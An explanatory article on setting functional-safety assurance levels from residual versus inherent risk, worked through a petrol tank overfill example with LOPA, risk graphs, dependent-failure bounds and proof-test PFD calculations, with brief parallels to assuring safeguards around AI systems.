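# Risk-based assurance thresholds when safety controls degrade in service

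## Hazards, controls and the risk that remains

Functional safety is the branch of safety engineering that deals with the equipment, and sometimes the people, that must act correctly when a dangerous condition arises. Its general standard is IEC 61508, which the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published in 1998 and 2000 and revised in 2010. Railways, carmakers and chemical plants have their own versions, such as IEC 61511 for process plants. Engineers use these standards to decide how much protection a hazardous system needs, and how much proof the protection needs, by estimating the risk that remains with the protection in place. The estimate holds only while the protection works as well as the analysts assumed. Both industrial equipment and the newer controls around AI systems can degrade after approval.

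In December 2005 petrol overflowed from a storage tank at Buncefield, a fuel depot north of London. About 300 tonnes had escaped by the time the vapour ignited and exploded. Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, then agreed on common standards for such tanks with the industry and the trade unions. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009) sets them out with worked examples.

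One of the examples is a petrol tank 20 metres high that holds 10,000 cubic metres and fills at up to 1,200 cubic metres an hour. A gauge shows the level, and filling should stop well before the top. If it does not, an alarm sounds at 19.72 metres and an operator has to end the transfer. If the operator fails too, a separate sensor at 19.92 metres triggers an automatic shut-off. At full flow the petrol rises four centimetres a minute, so the operator has five minutes before the shut-off should act, and the shut-off has two minutes before the petrol reaches the top.

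A *hazard* is a potential source of harm, here a large volume of petrol that can spill and form a flammable cloud. *Risk* combines the probability of harm with its severity. *Glossary* (Iddir, 2019) reproduces this definition from IEC 61511. A *control* is any technical or human measure that lowers the probability or the severity. The gauge, the alarm with its operator, the shut-off and the wall around the tank that keeps a spill from spreading are all controls. AI developers usually call controls safeguards.

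*Inherent risk* is the risk of a hazard before the analyst counts the controls in question. An engineer who wants to know how good the shut-off must be leaves only the shut-off out of the calculation, and still counts the gauge and whatever reduction the alarm provides. A figure for inherent risk therefore means little unless the reader knows which controls it excludes. *Residual risk* is what remains after the analyst has counted the controls at their assumed effectiveness. A control's *credit* is the risk reduction that the analyst attributes to it.

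Suppose, for illustration, that the gauge sticks during filling once in ten years and that the shut-off fails once in every hundred times it is needed. The shut-off then reduces overflows from once in ten years to once in a thousand. The Health and Safety Executive expects the alarm to take its reading from the same gauge, so the alarm would not sound when the gauge sticks and does not reduce this figure further. It reduces the risk only from other faults, such as a jammed inlet valve, and only if the operator has another way to stop the flow.

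*Tolerable risk* is the level of risk that the responsible body has decided to accept. For a single accident scenario that could kill between two and ten people, the Health and Safety Executive treats a likelihood below one in a million per year as broadly acceptable. Between one in a million and one in ten thousand per year, the site must show that it has reduced the risk as low as is reasonably practicable, which roughly means until the cost of reducing it further would grossly outweigh the benefit. For 11 to 50 deaths, the likelihood must be below one in ten million per year to be broadly acceptable. These figures are frequencies of fatal accidents, and an overflow kills people only if a cloud forms, something ignites it and somebody is close enough.

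Engineering cannot determine what level of risk is acceptable. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) treat this as a social and political matter that depends on who bears the risk and who benefits. They observe that societies seem to tolerate deaths on the road more readily than deaths in aircraft or trains, and they expect tolerance of harm from AI to vary in the same way and to change over time.

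### Safety functions and integrity levels

A *safety function* is a specific action that a protective system must take to reach or keep a safe state. For the tank, it might be to stop the flow when the liquid reaches 19.92 metres. This requires a sensor, a logic unit that interprets the signal, and a valve that closes. If any one of them fails, the function fails, so any rating has to cover all three. A valve sold as "SIL 2" cannot prevent an overflow without the sensor and logic unit.

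SIL stands for *safety integrity level*, one of four bands of required risk reduction. For functions called on no more than once a year, IEC 61508 uses the average *probability of failure on demand* (PFD), the chance that the function does not act when needed. The *risk reduction factor* is one divided by the PFD.

| Level | Average PFD | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.1 to 0.01 | 10 to 100 |
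| SIL 2 | 0.01 to 0.001 | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.001 to 0.0001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.0001 to 0.00001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

For functions in frequent or continuous use, such as a car's electronic steering control, the standard uses the rate of dangerous failures per hour instead. SIL 1 allows between one dangerous failure per million hours and one per 100,000 hours, and SIL 4 allows between one per billion hours and one per 100 million hours.

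Analysts choose a control's safety integrity level (SIL) based on the gap between inherent and tolerable risk. For large petrol tanks, the Health and Safety Executive sets SIL 1 as the minimum and prefers an automatic shut-off that is physically and electrically separate from the gauge. A shut-off with a single sensor, a logic unit and a valve that closes when it loses power should reach SIL 1 and may reach SIL 2.

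An alarm that relies on an operator's response is credited with much less risk reduction. Unless the whole arrangement meets IEC 61511, the analyst may not assume a PFD lower than 0.1, which reduces the risk tenfold at best. The operator has to notice the alarm, work out what is wrong, plan a response and carry it out before the tank overflows. Other alarms may mask the important one. On a well-run site the operator may never have met the situation before, and some operators hesitate to shut down when they could be criticised for it later. Even with formal analysis of human error, the guidance rules out SIL 2 or higher for a function that relies on an operator's response.

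### Reliability, evidence and permission

An engineer who calls a shut-off "good enough" may mean that it seldom fails, that there is strong evidence it seldom fails, or that the site is allowed to operate with it. People often treat these as the same claim, but one can be true while another is false.

A control's reliability describes how often it will fail when needed in its setting. Evidence is the reason for believing a particular figure. Bloomfield and Rushby ask for a separate judgement on each. The judgement about reliability might be that the probability of critical failure is below one in a billion per hour. They express the judgement about evidence as a degree of belief, such as 95 per cent, which means expecting to be wrong one time in twenty.

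If the tank's shut-off has passed ten annual tests in a row, and we treat each test as an independent trial, the record rules out only a PFD above about 0.26 with 95 per cent confidence. Showing that the PFD is no higher than 0.01 at the same confidence would take 299 trials without a failure, or about three centuries of annual tests. The shut-off may well be that reliable, but its test record could not establish this within the life of the tank.

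Engineers work around this by using the failure records of many similar devices. The Health and Safety Executive wants a site to use its own valid data where it has any, and accepts recognised outside databases where it does not. It also accepts a manufacturer's figures where the device type, duty and environment are similar. Each step away from the site's own equipment adds an assumption about similarity, so a PFD claimed for a shut-off from years of records at the same depot deserves more trust than the same PFD claimed from a catalogue entry.

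A design change can also make a system more reliable without strengthening the evidence for its reliability as much. Bloomfield and Rushby consider adding a second component, developed by a separate team to do the same job as the first, so that the system can compare their results. They have little doubt that this makes the system more reliable, but the size of the gain is very hard to establish because one cannot assume that the two components fail independently. The change probably improves safety a good deal but raises confidence in it much less. A simple, well-understood monitor that checks the main component's output can improve both safety and confidence.

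*Required assurance* consists of the reliability a control must reach and the strength of evidence the responsible body demands for it.

The decision to operate draws on both parts and on matters outside the control. The Health and Safety Executive's method assumes that anyone within 250 metres of an exploding tank dies unless a specially designed building protects them. A regulator could therefore refuse a tank near a school even if its shut-off is much better than that of a tank allowed on an empty headland. A site might also keep running for a week with a broken shut-off while somebody stands at the valve. A *gate* is a rule that permits, restricts or stops operation according to whether required assurance is met. Somebody has to decide what the gate requires and who may make exceptions, because a good PFD is not enough by itself to permit operation.

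### Random and systematic failure

Controls fail in two ways, and the numbers in the SIL table deal properly with only one of them.

Random hardware failures come from wear, corrosion and ageing. Nobody can predict when a particular switch will seize, but a large population of switches seizes at a fairly steady rate, which engineers can convert into a PFD. The *Functional Safety Podcast*, from the process-safety consultancy Kenexis, explains that the calculations used to check whether a design meets its SIL cover this kind of failure.

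Systematic failures come from mistakes in design, software or procedure. For example, someone sets the sensor too high because a drawing is wrong, the logic unit reads a broken sensor as a normal level, or a maintenance routine leaves the valve disconnected. The failure recurs whenever the same conditions do. An analyst can still estimate how often those conditions will arise, but the answer depends on the surroundings and changes with them.

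A second identical sensor gives good protection against a seized switch, since both are unlikely to seize at once, but it gives no protection against an error in the drawing that both were built from.

Engineers cannot look up a rate for design mistakes in a parts database, so to control them IEC 61508 requires competent people, controlled changes, verification and independent review. It rates each device for *systematic capability*, a measure of design quality, and the lowest rating in the chain limits the SIL of the whole function. The function must also have an adequate PFD and minimum levels of redundancy. This arrangement is sensible, but for software a SIL describes how carefully people built the product, and engineers must rely on judgement to link that care to a failure chance of one in a thousand.

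Requirements are a weak point even when software is built carefully. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no modern aircraft accident has come from software that departed from its specification. They trace the failures to requirements that missed or misjudged a hazard, as in the fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, whose designers had not dealt with the consequences of one faulty sensor. Aviation software is written under unusually strict rules, so other industries should not count on the same record. But a component can meet its specification and still cause an accident, and a PFD calculation does not capture that risk.

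Voting on the third edition of IEC 61508 closes on 13 November 2026, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the likely publication date. According to its scope (IEC, 2026), the new edition clarifies the difference between the SIL that a function requires and the systematic capability that its design achieves. It also clarifies how the standard treats artificial intelligence, human factors and security, but it limits the related requirements to the hazard and risk analysis and otherwise refers to outside guidance. The series sets no requirements against deliberate attack outside that analysis.

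### A fixed threshold and a changing control

A threshold set from residual risk is based on an assumed condition of the controls. In the invented example, the shut-off fails once in a hundred demands and the tank overflows once in a thousand years. If the shut-off deteriorates until it fails once in ten demands, the tank overflows once in a hundred years, but the approval on file still shows once in a thousand.

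People at the depot might not notice either. Operators read the gauge every day, so many of its faults become apparent. The shut-off may go years without a demand, and the Health and Safety Executive warns that such systems can develop faults that stay hidden until the system is needed. The regulator's main remedy is the *proof test*, a periodic test meant to reveal dangerous failures that would otherwise go undetected. It also asks sites to record every demand and failure and to revise the test interval accordingly. Formal assessments of the whole function are less frequent. Each system needs at least one, typically before it enters service, and another after a modification, an operating error or a failure to act. Slow decline doesn't prompt another assessment until a test or an accident exposes it.

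*Degradation* means any loss of a control's effectiveness after approval, sudden or gradual. *Drift* is the gradual kind that comes from change in the control, its inputs, its users or its surroundings, and it can happen while the control itself still works as designed. Suppose the depot raises its pumping rate in small steps over several years, from 1,200 to 2,400 cubic metres an hour. Tests of the sensor and valve would find nothing wrong, because the sensor still trips at 19.92 metres and the valve still closes as designed, but petrol now reaches the top in one minute instead of the two the design allowed. The Health and Safety Executive cautions that the more elaborate a risk analysis becomes, the harder it may be to assure over the long term that its assumptions remain valid. The assumption that failed at the depot was a pumping rate, which someone could have looked up. Controls around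 an AI system also rest on assumptions about the data it receives, the software around it, the habits of its users and the methods of its attackers, and a single measurement can seldom show whether any of these has changed.

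## How the remaining risk sets the required assurance

British fuel depots usually work out the SIL for a tank's shut-off by *layers of protection analysis* (LOPA), which an analyst can calculate by hand. The Center for Chemical Process Safety, an American industry body, developed the method in the 1990s with companies such as Dow (Chambers, 2020, *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach*). After Buncefield, the regulator and the industry settled on it for overfill protection.

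### Layers of protection analysis

The analyst takes one accident scenario at a time. For a petrol tank with invented figures, the steps are:

1. Choose the scenario and its tolerable frequency. Petrol overflows, catches fire and kills several workers, and the responsible body tolerates this once in 100,000 years, or 0.00001 a year.
2. Estimate how often something sets the scenario off, which analysts call the *initiating event*. Once in eight years (0.125 a year) somebody opens the valve to a tank that is already nearly full. The gauge still works.
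3. Multiply by the probability of the circumstances that turn the event into harm. The vapour ignites with people nearby one time in ten (0.1).
4. Multiply by the PFD of each independent control other than the one under design. The operator misses the alarm one time in ten (0.1).
5. Divide the tolerable frequency by the result. This gives the highest PFD that the new control may have.

Without the shut-off, fatal fires would happen 0.125 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00125 times a year, or once in 800 years. To reduce that to 0.00001 times a year, the shut-off may fail on at most 0.00001 / 0.00125 = 0.008 of demands, or eight in a thousand, which puts it in SIL 2.

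Now suppose the depot can no longer take credit for the alarm, perhaps because the operator has been given several more tanks to watch. Without the shut-off, fatal fires would happen once in 80 years, so the highest acceptable PFD drops by a factor of ten to 0.0008, which is SIL 3, even though the shut-off itself hasn't changed. If the depot keeps a shut-off that only just met the old limit, fatal fires would happen once in 10,000 years, ten times as often as the responsible body agreed to tolerate.

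The alarm in this example is already credited with the most risk reduction allowed for an ordinary alarm. Under the Health and Safety Executive's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, crediting it with more would make it a safety instrumented system, which has to meet IEC 61511.

Real tanks can overfill for several reasons. Chambers works through the example of a tank that a ship fills fifty times a year, using figures typical of the studies he has reviewed for the regulator over twenty years, though he doesn't endorse them for use elsewhere. Each fill takes a day, so a faulty gauge can cause an overfill only 13.7 per cent of the time, and he reduces the gauge's failure rate of 0.1 a year by that proportion. Staff line up the wrong tank once in 200 attempts, or 0.25 times a year. He then counts the alarm, a second operator's independent check and an existing automatic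 trip, each with a PFD of 0.1, but gives the alarm no credit when the gauge has failed or the inlet valve will not close. For a large vapour cloud, he includes the probabilities of calm weather (0.03) and ignition (0.8). Because the cloud could reach the public, the tolerable frequency is only 0.1 per million years.

| What starts the overfill | Starts per year | Explosions per million years | PFD still needed |
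|---|---|---|---|
| Gauge sticks or reads low | 0.0137 | 3.3 | 0.030 (SIL 1) |
| Wrong tank lined up | 0.25 | 6.0 | 0.017 (SIL 1) |
| Free space miscalculated | 0.25 | 6.0 | 0.017 (SIL 1) |
| Ship sends too much | 0.25 | 6.0 | 0.017 (SIL 1) |
| Inlet valve fails open | 0.0027 | 0.7 | 0.15 (no SIL) |
| All five together | | 21.9 | 0.0046 (SIL 2) |

An analyst who looked only at the worst single cause would specify SIL 1, but the five causes together require SIL 2. Chambers has often seen this mistake. Hazard study teams go through a plant's design line by line and can easily turn one line into one LOPA without noticing that other lines end in the same explosion. If the alarm lost its credit here too, the total would rise to about 184 explosions per million years and the required PFD would fall to 0.00054, which is again SIL 3.

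### Reaching a level by categories

A large chemical site has thousands of alarms and trips, and few companies will do this arithmetic for each. A *risk graph* replaces most of the numbers with categories. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Extension to Chapter 2. SIL Allocation and Allocation Methods* describes one that began in a German standard and was first used for machinery. The analyst chooses among four categories for consequence, two for how much of the time people are in the danger zone, two for whether they could escape, and three for how often the hazardous event would require the new safety function. These choices lead along the graph's branches to a SIL, which generally rises one level with each step up in frequency.

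The tank example gives a similar result here. If the alarm is counted, the shut-off faces 0.0125 demands a year, which is in the lowest of the three frequency categories (usually calibrated as below 0.1 a year). Without the alarm, it faces 0.125 a year, which is in the next category, so the requirement goes up a level.

A company has to calibrate the graph to its own tolerable risk. Lundteigen and Rausand give the formula:

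required PFD = tolerable frequency ÷ (exposure × chance of failing to escape × event frequency)

Risk graphs use the highest frequency in each category. If the tank's 0.1 for ignition with people nearby represents exposure and escape together, the lowest category gives 0.00001 ÷ (0.1 × 0.1) = 0.001, eight times stricter than the LOPA figure for the same tank. Working in broad bands requires this caution. *On the use of LOPA and risk graphs for SIL determination* (2014) describes the graph as a useful first pass before LOPA, though many companies still use it alone.

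Carmakers follow ISO 26262, which has four automotive safety integrity levels, from A to D. An engineer rates how badly a malfunction could injure people (severity), how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction matters (exposure), and whether the driver or others could avoid the harm (controllability). A malfunction gets level D only if it has the worst rating on all three, as losing the brakes on every wheel does. Each step down on any of the three lowers the level by one, until ordinary quality management is enough. The classes for exposure and controllability are roughly a factor of ten apart, so the scheme is a coarse version of the multiplication in LOPA. The ISO scheme leaves out how often the malfunction occurs, because the engineer assumes it has occurred.

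Machine builders who follow ISO 13849 choose among five performance levels, from a to e, by asking whether the injury would be slight or serious, whether exposure to the hazard is rare or frequent, and whether the worker could avoid harm. A press needs level e if it could crush a worker's hand at every cycle and moves too fast for the worker to pull away. Each level corresponds to a range of dangerous failure rates, and level e allows fewer than one dangerous failure per ten million hours.

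The methods differ in which controls the analyst may count before setting the requirement.

| Method | Controls counted beforehand | Controls left out |
|---|---|---|
| LOPA | Every independent control except the one under design | The control under design, and any control that the initiating event disables |
| Risk graph | Other protection, through the event frequency; restricted access and escape | Safety instrumented systems |
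| Automotive levels | The driver's and others' ability to avoid harm; independent measures outside the system | Safety mechanisms inside the system under analysis |
| Machinery levels | Guards and other measures independent of the safety function | The safety function under design |

A second operator at a fuel depot can lower the safety integrity level (SIL) required of the shut-off, but a backup circuit inside a brake controller does not lower the controller's automotive safety integrity level. The methods can also disagree on the same facts. *Techniques for Assigning A Target Safety Integrity Level* (Summers, 1998) applied several of them to a reactor that could run away, burst and wreck its control room. Team judgement, a table of consequences and a matrix of severity against likelihood all gave SIL 3, but the risk graph gave SIL 4, which requires ten times the reliability.

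### What the argument assumes

Whichever method a company uses, the case for setting a threshold from residual risk rests on four premises:

1. Each existing control reduces the risk by the amount that the analyst credits to it.
2. The controls fail independently, or the analyst has allowed for the ways in which they fail together.
3. Somebody has measured the credit under conditions like those on the site.
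4. The credit stays accurate for as long as the permission to operate lasts.

If all four hold, a new control only needs to reduce the remaining risk to the level that the responsible body tolerates. Reducing it further costs money and is not required.

The reviews that followed Buncefield give some idea of how often the premises hold on paper. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) examined 15 studies that fuel-storage companies had sent to the regulator. One company had multiplied its risk by 0.2 for staff training and by 0.5 for its fire alarm and emergency procedures. Together these cut the calculated risk tenfold, the width of a SIL band, and the reviewers suggested removing both. Another company credited its alarm with a PFD of 0.1 after counting failure of the gauge as a cause of overfilling. Its calculation suggested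 that the tank needed no further protection. The reviewers concluded that correcting the study's errors could raise the requirement to SIL 1 or higher, and the company later decided to install a SIL 2 system. The reviewers worked from documents without inspecting the sites, so they assessed the quality of the arguments but did not establish how safe the tanks were.

The figures also often had no measurements behind them. In *A discussion of some common pitfalls*, Chambers and Pearson (2011) looked at a later round of studies and found claims that an operator would make a given error only once in a thousand attempts. The regulator's specialists consider that rate very low and in need of strong evidence. All one engineer knew about his company's figures was that it had always used them. Other studies took their ignition probabilities from blowouts on offshore platforms, which are very different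 from a petrol cloud over a depot.

If the hypothetical tank's operator missed one alarm in a thousand, fatal fires would happen once in 80,000 years without any shut-off. The required PFD would be 0.8, and the depot would need no SIL-rated equipment. The cap of 0.1 on ordinary alarms prevents this result, but an analyst can enter an optimistic human error rate elsewhere, such as in the estimate of how often staff open the wrong valve.

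Chambers and Pearson point out that a site's history of human errors already reflects the controls in place at the time. For example, overfills may have started only once in eight years because an attentive supervisor caught most mistakes early. An analyst who uses that rate and also credits the supervisor as a separate control counts the same protection twice. When the supervisor leaves, overfills start more often and the credited control is gone too.

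Degradation invalidates the premise that the credit given to a safeguard stays accurate. For equipment used only in emergencies, that accuracy depends partly on the interval between proof tests. The SIL bands can also hide the change. Suppose the tank's operator slowly becomes less reliable. The shut-off's required PFD falls in proportion, but it stays within SIL 2 until the operator misses eight alarms in ten. By then a shut-off with a PFD of 0.008 leaves eight times the tolerable risk, but a manager who compares only the levels sees that SIL 2 is required and SIL 2 is installed. To notice degradation, a site has to keep the calculated PFD and the assumptions behind it on file.

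### Controls that fail together

LOPA multiplies the PFDs of different controls, which is correct only if the failure of one control doesn't make the failure of another more likely. Chambers and Pearson call two layers sufficiently independent when a failure in one cannot cause a dependent failure in the other. Many of the depots' studies did not show this independence. For example, two alarms might rely on the same operator, or an alarm and its supposedly independent backup might both need the same valve to close. IEC 61511 allows layers to share a part if that part fails far less often than the rest of each layer. Chambers and Pearson think this is hard to demonstrate once design and procedural faults are included.

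An analyst who knows nothing about how two failures are related can still put limits on the chance that both happen. If one control fails with probability *p* and the other with probability *q*, then:

max(0, *p* + *q* − 1) ≤ probability that both fail ≤ min(*p*, *q*)

These are the *Fréchet bounds*. The upper bound holds because two controls cannot both fail more often than either one fails. The lower bound holds because the chance that at least one fails is *p* + *q* minus the chance that both do, and this cannot exceed one. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed framework for evaluating AI systems, gives the example of two controls that fail with probabilities 0.1 and 0.2. The probability that both fail is between 0 and 0.1. Multiplying the two probabilities would give 0.02, so the true figure could be five times that. The lower bound matters only for poor controls, such as two with failure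 probabilities of 0.7 and 0.6, which must fail together at least 30 per cent of the time.

For the tank, the alarm fails with probability 0.1 and the shut-off with probability 0.008. If the failures are independent, both fail with probability 0.0008. If they are not, that probability could be as high as 0.008, which is the case where the operator misses the alarm whenever the shut-off fails. Fatal fires would then occur once in 10,000 years, the same rate as with no alarm. An analyst with no evidence about the dependence between two controls can safely credit only the better one.

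The upper bound is usually too pessimistic, but even a little dependence can substantially raise the chance that both controls fail. Suppose one shut-off failure in ten comes from a cause that also defeats the alarm, such as a jammed valve that both rely on, and the other shut-off failures are independent of the alarm. The chance that both fail is then about 0.0015, nearly twice the figure from multiplying the two failure probabilities, and fatal fires are nearly twice as frequent as is tolerable. This could happen even if each control performed exactly as specified when tested alone.

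ISO 26262 addresses the same problem by letting designers split a requirement between redundant parts. For example, two headlights can each meet level A and together satisfy level B, provided that no single fault puts out both. This is sensible where an engineer can trace the wiring to find common causes, but they are harder to trace when the shared element is a tired operator or a mistaken assumption in both specifications.

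### Grading by what could happen

The rival rule avoids these premises by grading a system on the harm it could do without its controls, so a control never lowers the grade. In the simple version, which Summers calls "consequence only", an accident that could kill one person requires SIL 2, one that could kill several requires SIL 3, and one that could kill people in the surrounding community requires SIL 4. Some small chemical companies went further and adopted the motto "a safety system is a safety system and therefore should be SIL 3". Under either version, the tank's shut-off would need SIL 3 from the start, and losing the alarm would not change that.

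Srivastava proposes a similar rule for AI systems. A possible harm counts as high-consequence if it is severe or irreversible, and this classification triggers stricter evidence requirements regardless of any controls. A good control can still help a system win approval, because the approving authority compares the residual risk with what it tolerates. Srivastava reports no empirical validation of the framework.

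Cost is the strongest reason to grade assurance by residual risk. Summers notes that cost rises most when a system must be better than SIL 1, because designers then use duplicate and dissimilar devices. A company that must build every shut-off to SIL 3 has less money for other protection, and it gains little from adding an independent alarm if the alarm does not reduce what it must spend on the shut-off.

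Maintenance teams also have limited attention. In *What is Good Practice for the Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems*, Wood describes the Ineos chlorine works at Runcorn. After IEC 61508 appeared, the site stopped classifying protective systems by consequence and graded 4,460 of them by the risk reduction each had to provide. It put 140 in SIL 2 and 1,120 in SIL 1, and found that the other 3,200 needed to reduce risk less than tenfold. When it seemed that the regulator might apply the full standard to those 3,200 as well, the site feared that the extra work would draw attention away from the 1,260 that mattered most. Wood worked for the company that would have paid for this work, but the concern is reasonable, because a team that must treat every alarm as critical will probably test the important ones less carefully.

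The first argument for grading by consequence is that the depot or its consultant usually chooses how much risk reduction to credit to the alarm, and a higher credit lets the depot buy a cheaper shut-off. The post-Buncefield reviews show that generous credits were common, but not that companies inflated them on purpose. Most of the 15 studies recommended new or better SIL-rated protection, and some of their estimates were too cautious. Still, an honest analyst with poor data faces the same temptation to be generous as a dishonest one, because decades may pass before a failure exposes the error.

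Grading by consequence also works where there is little history. Summers considers it especially appropriate for processes too new for anyone to estimate how often things go wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby find it plausible to consider worst cases for general-purpose AI models, whose developers may not know how they will be used. They also want developers to examine representative uses, because a minor harm can become intolerable when a system repeats it on a vast scale.

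The consequence-only method can require too little risk reduction, even though Summers calls it the most conservative of the six she compares. Suppose overfills at the tank start five times a year, the operator still misses one alarm in ten, and the vapour always ignites with workers nearby. The shut-off then needs a PFD of 0.00002, which is SIL 4, but the consequence table still gives SIL 3. Because the method ignores frequency, the SIL it gives does not rise when initiating events become more frequent or an upstream control weakens.

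Some industries set a minimum safety integrity level (SIL), whatever the risk calculation gives. Norwegian offshore operators follow a guideline with minimum SILs for standard safety functions, calculated from field data. The Health and Safety Executive similarly sets a minimum of SIL 1 for large petrol tanks. These minimums limit how much a company can save by overstating its other controls.

The two rules can also be combined, with each setting one part of the required assurance. Residual risk is the better guide to how reliable a control must be, because it takes account of how often the control will have to act. Inherent consequence is the better guide to how strong the evidence must be, because the harm from a mistaken credit depends on how severe the accident would be. The tank's shut-off would then still need a PFD of 0.008, but the depot's evidence for the alarm's tenfold credit would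 have to be strong enough for an accident with several deaths. Twenty-nine realistic drills in a row without a miss would support a PFD of 0.1 with 95 per cent confidence, by the zero-failure arithmetic that Srivastava sets out. A depot could complete these drills within a few years, though operators who expect a drill may respond better than they would to an unexpected alarm.

### Safety integrity levels for software

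These calculations all assume that an engineer can estimate the finished control's probability of failure, which is difficult when the control contains software. IEC 61508 lists development techniques such as code review and structured testing, and recommends more of them, and more strongly, as the SIL rises. Critics object that this makes the label circular, because software counts as SIL 3 if its developers followed the SIL 3 procedure, although nobody has shown that it fails less than once in a thousand demands. Testing could show this in principle, but 95 per cent confidence would require 2,995 trials without a failure, all drawn from the conditions that the software will meet in service. Showing a rate below one failure per billion hours at the same confidence would take about three billion failure-free hours, or some 340,000 years.

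Defenders reply that a software SIL limits how much an analyst may claim for a safety function that depends on the software. They say it should not be read as a measured failure rate, because software failures are systematic and their rate depends on how often the triggering inputs arrive. They also regard careful development as the best available way to keep mistakes out. Aviation's good record with software that meets its specification lends this some support. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the methods behind that record as mostly elementary: code review, automated checks and testing, with very little mathematical proof. These methods are slow and expensive, but engineers know how to carry them out.

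The aviation record suggests that rigour makes software more reliable, at least at the strict end of the scale. But the critics are right that the record does not show a tenfold improvement with each step up in rigour. Analysts assume that improvement when they divide the risk by 1,000 for a SIL 3 function that contains software. An analyst who has to use such a figure would do well to treat it as a judgement and check whether the conclusion still holds if the software is ten times less reliable.

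The defence is weaker for components that learn from data. Reviewers of conventional software can usually work out what the code will do and compare it with a specification. Bloomfield and Rushby observe that engineers currently have little detailed understanding of how a machine-learning component works, so they must rely on random testing, robustness checks and red-teaming, in which testers try to make the system misbehave. These methods give very low confidence. Careful development therefore justifies less confidence in such a component than in a conventional program, and Bloomfield and Rushby instead seek assurance from the surrounding design, for example from a simpler guard that engineers can verify thoroughly.

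## What a control is worth between tests

The tank's shut-off must fail on no more than 0.8% of demands to keep fatal fires within the tolerable frequency. Its faults can stay hidden, so the depot knows its condition only just after a proof test. The chance that it will fail on demand then grows until the next test.

### From a failure rate to a PFD

Suppose the sensor, logic unit and valve together develop hidden dangerous failures at a rate of 1.6 per million hours, or about once in 71 years. Engineers call this rate λ. Green and Bell (2017), in *Proof Testing… A key performance indicator for designers and end users*, use the same figure to show how the test interval affects a safety function with no duplicated parts. The calculation has three steps:

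1. A working device has the same small chance of failing in every hour. The probability that it still works after *t* hours is exp(−λ*t*), so the probability that it has failed is 1 − exp(−λ*t*).
2. As long as λ*t* stays below about 0.1, the result is very close to λ*t*. After a year, or 8,760 hours, the exact figure for the shut-off is 0.0139 and the approximation gives 0.0140.
3. Technicians test the shut-off every *T* hours, find any failure and repair it at once. The PFD starts from zero after each test and rises in a nearly straight line to λ*T*, so its average is λ*T*/2.

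A graph of the PFD over several years has a sawtooth shape. With yearly tests the average is 0.0070, which meets the target of 0.008. With a test every two years it is 0.0140, which misses the target and drops the shut-off from SIL 2 to SIL 1, although nobody has changed the equipment. The longest interval that meets the target is 10,000 hours, or just under fourteen months.

The average PFD is also the fraction of time for which the function is out of action, as Lundteigen and Rausand explain in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*. For the shut-off this averages 61 hours a year, but the downtime comes in rare, long outages. About 71 yearly tests in 72 find nothing wrong, so a manager may never see a failed test. When a test does find a failure, it has been there for six months on average.

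### What automatic diagnostics find

Many devices also check themselves. A logic unit can detect a broken wire or a sensor signal outside its possible range and raise an alarm within seconds. Brissaud and Oliveira (2015), in *Average probability of a dangerous failure on demand*, divide dangerous failures into those that diagnostics find as they occur, those that stay hidden until a proof test, and those that only a real demand reveals.

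Suppose the shut-off's total rate of dangerous failures is 3.2 per million hours and diagnostics detect half of them. The undetected half is the hidden rate of 1.6 per million hours used above. A detected failure leaves the tank unprotected only until somebody repairs it. If repairs take 24 hours, these failures add 0.00004 to the average PFD, which is negligible. If repairs take a month and the depot keeps filling the tank, they add 0.0012, which raises the total above 0.008. The depot avoids this addition if it stops filling during repairs.

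Diagnostics do much less for the valve, which stands open for months, so someone has to close it to test whether it will close. Rausand and Lundteigen point out in *Imperfect Proof-Testing* that most faults in a shutdown valve are almost impossible to diagnose while the valve is not moving.

### Average or peak

Even with yearly tests, the shut-off's PFD rises above the target of 0.008 after about seven months and reaches 0.014 just before the next test. The shut-off still complies because the Health and Safety Executive's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry* measures integrity by the average PFD.

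This is sensible if overfills are equally likely at any time of year. The tolerable frequency is an average over many years, and the long-run number of fatal fires then depends only on the average PFD. Here a fatal fire would happen about once in 114,000 years, within the limit of once in 100,000. If the PFD were never allowed to exceed 0.008, the depot would have to test roughly twice as often, every seven months, and would pay for more protection than the responsible body asked for.

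The average is misleading when demands cluster. Suppose staff open the wrong valve only in the three busiest months of the year, which fall just before the yearly test. The average PFD in those months is 0.012, so fatal fires occur at about 1.5 times the tolerable frequency. If the depot moved the test to just before the busy season, the average PFD in those months would be below 0.002, with no extra testing.

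An average over the whole interval is also of little use in deciding whether to accept a delivery today, because it includes the safer months that have already passed and depends on the next test happening on time. A gate could use the average to approve the test interval and the PFD expected on the due date, 0.014 in this example, as the ceiling for daily operation. This would require no more tests than using the average alone, but the shut-off's PFD would exceed the ceiling as soon as a test was late.

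### Tests that miss some failures

So far we have assumed that the proof test finds every hidden failure. Gabriel, Hildebrandt and Menck (2016), in *PFD Calculation Considering Imperfect Proof Tests*, call this overly optimistic for many applications. Some components, such as the powder canisters that suppress explosions, would not survive a test. Technicians cannot reach other components while the plant is running, or could reach them only by exposing themselves to high pressure or toxic material. Green and Bell add that tests often do not check whether a valve closes fully. At the depot, a technician might lift the sensor's float by hand and watch the valve close with no petrol flowing. The valve could pass this test and still fail to close against a full flow.

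*Test coverage*, *C*, is the share of hidden dangerous failures that a proof test can find. The rest stay until an overhaul every *M* hours, when the depot replaces the equipment or restores it to as-new condition. Rausand and Lundteigen calculate the average PFD by adding the two parts:

average PFD = *C*λ*T*/2 + (1 − *C*)λ*M*/2

With 90 per cent coverage, yearly tests and an overhaul every ten years, this gives 0.0063 + 0.0070 = 0.0133. The tenth of failures that the test cannot detect contributes more than the other nine tenths, because each one stays hidden for an average of five years instead of six months. The shut-off misses its target even though the depot has done every test on time. The yearly average rises from 0.0070 in the first year to 0.0084 in the second and 0.0196 in the tenth.

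| Test interval | Coverage | Overhaul interval | Average PFD | Meets 0.008? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 100% | None needed | 0.0070 | Yes |
| 2 years | 100% | None needed | 0.0140 | No |
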